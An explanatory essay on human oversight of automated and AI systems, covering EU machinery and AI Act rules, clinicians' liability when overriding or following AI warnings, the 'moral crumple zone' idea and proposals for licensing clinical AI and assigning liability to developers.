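A light curtain and a voice in a headset both limit what a worker can do, but the light curtain only stops the machine, while the voice gives the worker commands. When something breaks the light curtain's beam, it stops one dangerous movement, and the worker can then step back and decide what to do next. A needless stop loses some production, and everyone notices it.

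The effects of bad direction are harder to see. A workload that is 5% too high may cause no problem today but a shoulder injury in three years. By then, it may be impossible to tell whether the software, the line speed or something else caused the injury. Workers can also recognise an unsafe movement more easily than an unsafe pace.

The good record of a simple safety controller doesn't justify letting software direct a whole shift. A plant can let a machine stop a dangerous movement without human approval, but someone who knows the workers should be able to reduce the pace. At the Belgian plant, workers have a say in how often they rotate between stations, while managers set the workload. Team leaders and a safety adviser take part in the final stages of planning the workload, but they work for the company, whose output would fall if they reduced it.

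### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and mainly concerns the design of machines. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

Under the new Regulation's ergonomic principles, designers should avoid a "machine-determined work rate" and monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. The second principle fits Bainbridge's warning about monitoring. The 2006 directive already contained both principles, and assembly lines have continued to set the pace of work, so the new Regulation alone is unlikely to slow them down.

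It is stricter about machines that move around by themselves. If such a machine needs a remote supervisor, she may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. She may do these things only when its protective devices are working and she can see its movements and working area. The machine can't run while the supervisory system is off. Its own control system must keep performing the safety functions, even when she gives an order.

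The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act and requires the European Commission to later add rules for AI similar to those in the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. These rules will cover AI that performs a safety function, but not a camera that checks only for assembly faults unrelated to safety.

The AI Act still classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, so these systems will need human oversight.

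| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems that manage workers |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new requirements for AI safety functions in machinery |

The Belgian plant's software could fall partly outside these rules, because scheduling software that only follows fixed instructions may not count as AI under the Act, even if it sets the same pace as a system that learns.

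## Who answers for harm when supervision fails

When a rule requires a human supervisor, that person becomes an obvious target for blame if something goes wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who sees a lump on a patient's thyroid ultrasound and takes it for a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning and it is wrong, the patient gets unnecessary care that could harm him. If she overrides it and it is right, his cancer goes untreated for longer and she could be liable for the delay.

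### The thyroid doctor's choice

Wrongly overriding a warning carries more legal risk than wrongly accepting one. Suppose software flags 100 lumps that doctors think are harmless, and four turn out to be cancer. If the doctors override every warning, they spare 96 patients a needless biopsy but delay four diagnoses, and the records in those four cases show that the software was right. If they accept every warning, they order 96 needless biopsies, but few of those patients will sue, because a biopsy rarely does lasting harm and the warning seems to justify it. Overriding also takes more work, since the doctor has to document her reasons and reassure the patient. Doctors may therefore reject few false alarms even when they are free to do so.

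The doctor isn't liable just because she was wrong. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. If the doctor recorded why the lump looked like a cyst and booked a follow-up scan, she has a reasonable defence. But she still has to go through the lawsuit, and jurors who know about the cancer may find the warning more convincing than it seemed at the time.

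Judging a decision in hindsight is even less fair when there was no right answer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the doctor would rather watch and wait, and the guidelines don't settle the matter. The doctor will look careless if she overrides the AI and the clot grows, or if she follows it and the patient bleeds.

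A doctor who disagrees with the AI could defer to it, overrule it or ask a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues think each option can be right, but none is right for every disagreement. A colleague's opinion has a legal advantage, because it is evidence of what another careful doctor would have done. But asking for one takes up a second doctor's time, so a hospital can't require it for every false alarm.

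### Has responsibility moved to doctors?

Toro-Tobon and his co-authors argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from the companies that develop AI to the doctors who use it. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this review. It lets companies introduce AI quickly, but it relies on busy clinicians to reliably catch the software's errors while caring for patients. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, makes a similar complaint, calling clinician review a "crutch" for manufacturers.

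The evidence on automation bias supports the claim that review is not a reliable failsafe. The claim about responsibility needs more care, because doctors have always answered for how they use fallible tests. However, they can check less of an AI system than of other tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a doctor can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect by herself that the software is becoming less accurate.

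How far responsibility has moved also depends on the product. The thyroid tool analyses medical images, so regulators treat it as a medical device and its maker must meet their safety requirements. General-purpose chatbots often face no such regulation, so when a family doctor consults one, her review may be the only check on its advice.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation in a similar way.

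One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needed their readings, handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the wings lost lift. The angle of the wings to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

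American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The autopilot had also met its certification standard, which required it to give the pilots a set amount of time to take over. Elish argues that this made the pilots the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

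She finds the same pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off cooling pumps partly because of misleading instrument readings about the water level. In a third case, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to its operators that it had delivered nothing. The blame in that case fell on the manufacturer. The operators' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

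Elish chose a few famous accidents and relied largely on press coverage, so she can't show how often operators take unfair blame. She also writes about public opinion, not legal liability. The operators in her first two cases made serious mistakes, so a person can be in a moral crumple zone and still deserve part of the blame.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her as one. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road and braked, but Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring job, which people do badly, and had disabled built-in automatic braking that might have stopped the car.

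### When blaming the supervisor is fair

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who think a clinician can protect patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene. These are also reasonable conditions for blaming her when a patient is harmed. Training should be another condition, because a manual can describe a tool's weaknesses without teaching anyone to spot them.

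| Condition | In the thyroid example | Who should answer if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows how often the tool's warnings are false for lumps like this one | The developer, if it withheld the figures, or the hospital, if it didn't pass them on |
| Time | She has a few minutes to compare the warning with the scan | The managers who set her schedule |
| Power to act | She can reject the warning and arrange a follow-up scan | The hospital |
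| Training | She has practised on scans that the tool got wrong | The hospital, or the developer if it promised to train her |

If all four conditions hold and she ignores an obvious error, blaming her is fair. If one is missing, she may still be to blame for a mistake unrelated to the missing condition. The remote agent in the Austin school bus case, for example, could be answerable for misreading a clear picture, but not for a design that let one answer send the car past the bus.

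*Beyond Automation* argues that regulators shouldn't assign responsibility just by having a human sign off on an algorithm's work. When a doctor reviews scans, the hospital could keep better evidence of whether she had enough time to check the algorithm's work and used that time, such as how long she had each scan open and how many other cases she reviewed that hour. These records could protect her if the hospital gave her 20 seconds per scan, or count against her if she had ten minutes and used five seconds.

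### Europe's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act comes close to making these conditions a legal duty. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires companies to design AI so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the AI, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, takes this to mean that overseers must have the authority and technical means to adapt or switch off the system. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a hospital could hardly claim to support its overseers if it gave them no time for oversight.

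Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed the requirements for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The requirements for AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

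The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter training requirement in Article 26 will still apply to people who oversee high-risk systems.

LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of regulated products, where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. A committee of the European Parliament has largely kept the Commission's wider reform of device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Germany's association of technical inspection companies, whose members test products for a living, objected to moving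 devices to the other section in September (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

The change would matter because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. After the change, unless lawmakers added such a requirement, a hospital could use the thyroid tool without any explicit EU duty to give its overseer training and authority.

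### Compensation in Europe

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't compensate injured patients. The main new law on compensation is the Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

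Because patients can rarely inspect an AI system, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that the system was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

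The Directive also limits how far a company can shift blame to a doctor. If a patient is injured because a tool was defective and a doctor carelessly missed the error, the company's liability to the patient is not reduced. The company may recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled. In Europe, then, having a clinician in the loop protects the developer less than Toro-Tobon's argument suggests.

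Some patients will still have no one to claim from, because liability law compensates for defects and carelessness, and a patient may be injured without either. A tool that is 95% accurate, as its maker stated, will be wrong in one case in 20, and a court may not consider an expected error a defect. If it doesn't, and the doctor was reasonably careful, neither the maker nor the doctor is liable.

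### The doctor's role in American law

American law gives developers more reason to keep a doctor involved. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical software does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions". In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software, for instance by tolerating software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

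For exempt software, the doctor's review partly replaces the regulator's. If the doctor has no time for that review, the patient has neither safeguard. This gap supports Toro-Tobon's argument better than the thyroid case does, because software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption.

Having a doctor involved can also help a manufacturer in court. Under a rule that most states apply to prescription drugs and medical devices, a company that properly warns the doctor about a product's risks generally doesn't have to warn the patient. Courts haven't settled how this rule applies to AI, but it might give a company a legal reason to keep a doctor involved even when she doesn't improve the AI's accuracy.

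If no clinician takes part in a patient's care, there may be no doctor to sue for malpractice, and the AI can't be sued. The patient could sue the clinic for negligence in choosing or monitoring the system, but courts have no settled standard for its performance. They might compare it with an average doctor, with other AI systems or with its maker's claims. The patient could also sue the developer over a defective product. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app go ahead.

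Permission to use AI doesn't settle who is responsible when it causes harm. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) discusses a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Even if such a bill passed, courts would still have to decide whose conduct, or which product, to judge when a prescription was wrong.

### Licensing AI like a practitioner

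Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licensing system in *JAMA* in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much doctors will add to AI, but both want autonomous systems to earn the right to practise. Bergman explained the stages to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. The AI takes the American medical licensing exams and any relevant specialist exams, and has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
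2. It works in a clinic under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does, and clinicians review its cases for a set number of patients.
3. It gets a licence for certain tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence expires after a year or two, and renewal depends on continued monitoring.

A new federal office would run the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it. The clinic or hospital would have to test the system on its own patients, pass difficult cases to people and report harm. The three authors call the FDA's existing rules "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026). One advantage of the scheme is that it tests a system where it will be used.

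In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) responded to an earlier version of the licensing idea by Bressman and colleagues. They raised the main difficulty, which is who would be responsible. Losing a licence doesn't deter software, so the penalty has to fall on a company. The licence would therefore need to name the developer, the clinic or both, and set out the duties of each.

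Suspending an AI system's licence would also be harder than suspending a doctor's. When a regulator suspends one doctor, her patients can usually see another. If 500 clinics use the same faulty model, the regulator may have to stop all of them from using it at once. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A regulator might leave a faulty system running there because patients would otherwise have no care.

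*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) proposes rules for AI adapted from those for nurse practitioners, who can work independently in some American states but need a doctor's oversight in others. The FDA would let the lowest-risk systems work alone. For the rest, a trained doctor would follow a written protocol that sets out how she oversees the AI and which of its functions are switched on. A regulator could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, her authority to supervise AI.

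The proposal might put the doctor back in the moral crumple zone, but she would have training and could switch functions off, so blaming her would be fairer than blaming someone who only signs the output. It also assumes that a doctor is available, at least remotely, so it would do little for a clinic that wants autonomous AI because it can't find a doctor.

### Narrower duties for clinicians

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes that the law and hospitals expect less of each clinician. The Regulatory Review describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray could hardly have discovered this flaw.

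In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, along with training and support. The thyroid doctor might have to check that the image is clear and that a biopsy suits this patient, but would not have to judge whether the algorithm is sound. In the long term, he wants the FDA to test AI with minimal help from clinicians, so it can be used where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its work.

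Someone else has to take over the duties that clinicians give up, but Price himself points out that many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally. If the law narrowed doctors' duties before anyone had the money and skill to do the testing, errors that they now sometimes catch would reach patients. A doctor with a narrow role might also say nothing about an error outside it, so she should still have to report any serious fault she notices.

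Patients may also object. In an international survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for the specialist performing an endoscopy to oversee the AI. They were not asked whether they would still want this if oversight made the results worse.

### Making developers or operators pay

A third approach is to make the companies that build or run autonomous AI pay for the harm it does. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The argument is that developers, unlike patients, can find and correct faults.

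The main objection to holding the company liable is cost. Doctronic charges $4 to renew a prescription. If one renewal in 100,000 caused an injury and the average payment were $400,000, compensation would use up the whole fee. The company would have to raise its price, make fewer mistakes or close the service. If it closed, some patients would go without their drugs, a harm that liability law doesn't cover. But the injuries caused by renewals would cost $4 per renewal whoever paid for them. If the company isn't liable, the injured patients bear that cost, and the company has less reason to prevent the next injury.

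Developers also don't fully control how hospitals use their tools. A hospital may use a tool on children when the developer tested it only on adults, or ignore a warning to install an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* sensibly suggests that developers answer for the tool's stated purpose, documented limits and updates; hospitals for choosing, testing and monitoring it; and clinicians for applying its output to the patient. To protect patients from disputes over who is responsible, the law could let them claim full compensation from either the developer or the hospital and leave the two to divide the cost.

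Some campaigners want less liability. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* describes a model state law that would limit damages for pain and suffering if a company follows the rules of a supervised trial. The limit could bring more companies into the market, but it would reduce compensation for some patients much more than for others. A retired patient has no wages to lose, so pain and suffering may make up most of the claim. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model law, would recognise autonomous AI as a new type of healthcare provider.

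All these schemes work only if someone notices the harm. Morrell and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that people report 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices. If the same rate held for AI, 1,000 incidents would produce about five reports. A company could therefore face few claims either because its system was safe or because patients didn't know the system had harmed them.

### Can an AI supervisor be accountable?

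An AI supervisor can do some of what accountability requires. It can keep a full record of what it detected and did, and its developer can correct it after a mistake. But it has nothing to lose and no assets to compensate anyone with, which is one reason Parsons and Rodman think only a person can take responsibility for an outcome. Companies also lack feelings, but courts hold them liable because they have assets and managers who can change how they operate.

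Lawmakers could give a robot its own money to pay for damage it causes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots that would make them responsible for such damage. But a company would still have to fund the robot, and it could provide too little to compensate injured people. Compulsory insurance in the company's name would protect them better.

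Who should answer for an AI supervisor's mistake depends partly on the AI's powers. If AI Consult fails to warn about a wrong dose, the clinical officer still answers for the prescription, although the clinic shares the blame if it told her to rely on the check. If an AI vetoes a drug that a patient needs and the clinical officer can't override it, responsibility should move to the hospital that gave the AI the veto, and to the developer if the software was defective. When one AI supervises another, the companies behind them may blame each other, so their contract should state who compensates the patient.

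Patients also want more than money. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that they should be able to find out who is answerable for an AI-assisted decision, have a person reconsider it, learn the reasons for it and get a remedy if it caused avoidable harm. An autonomous clinic could meet the first demand by printing the responsible company's name and contact number on every prescription.
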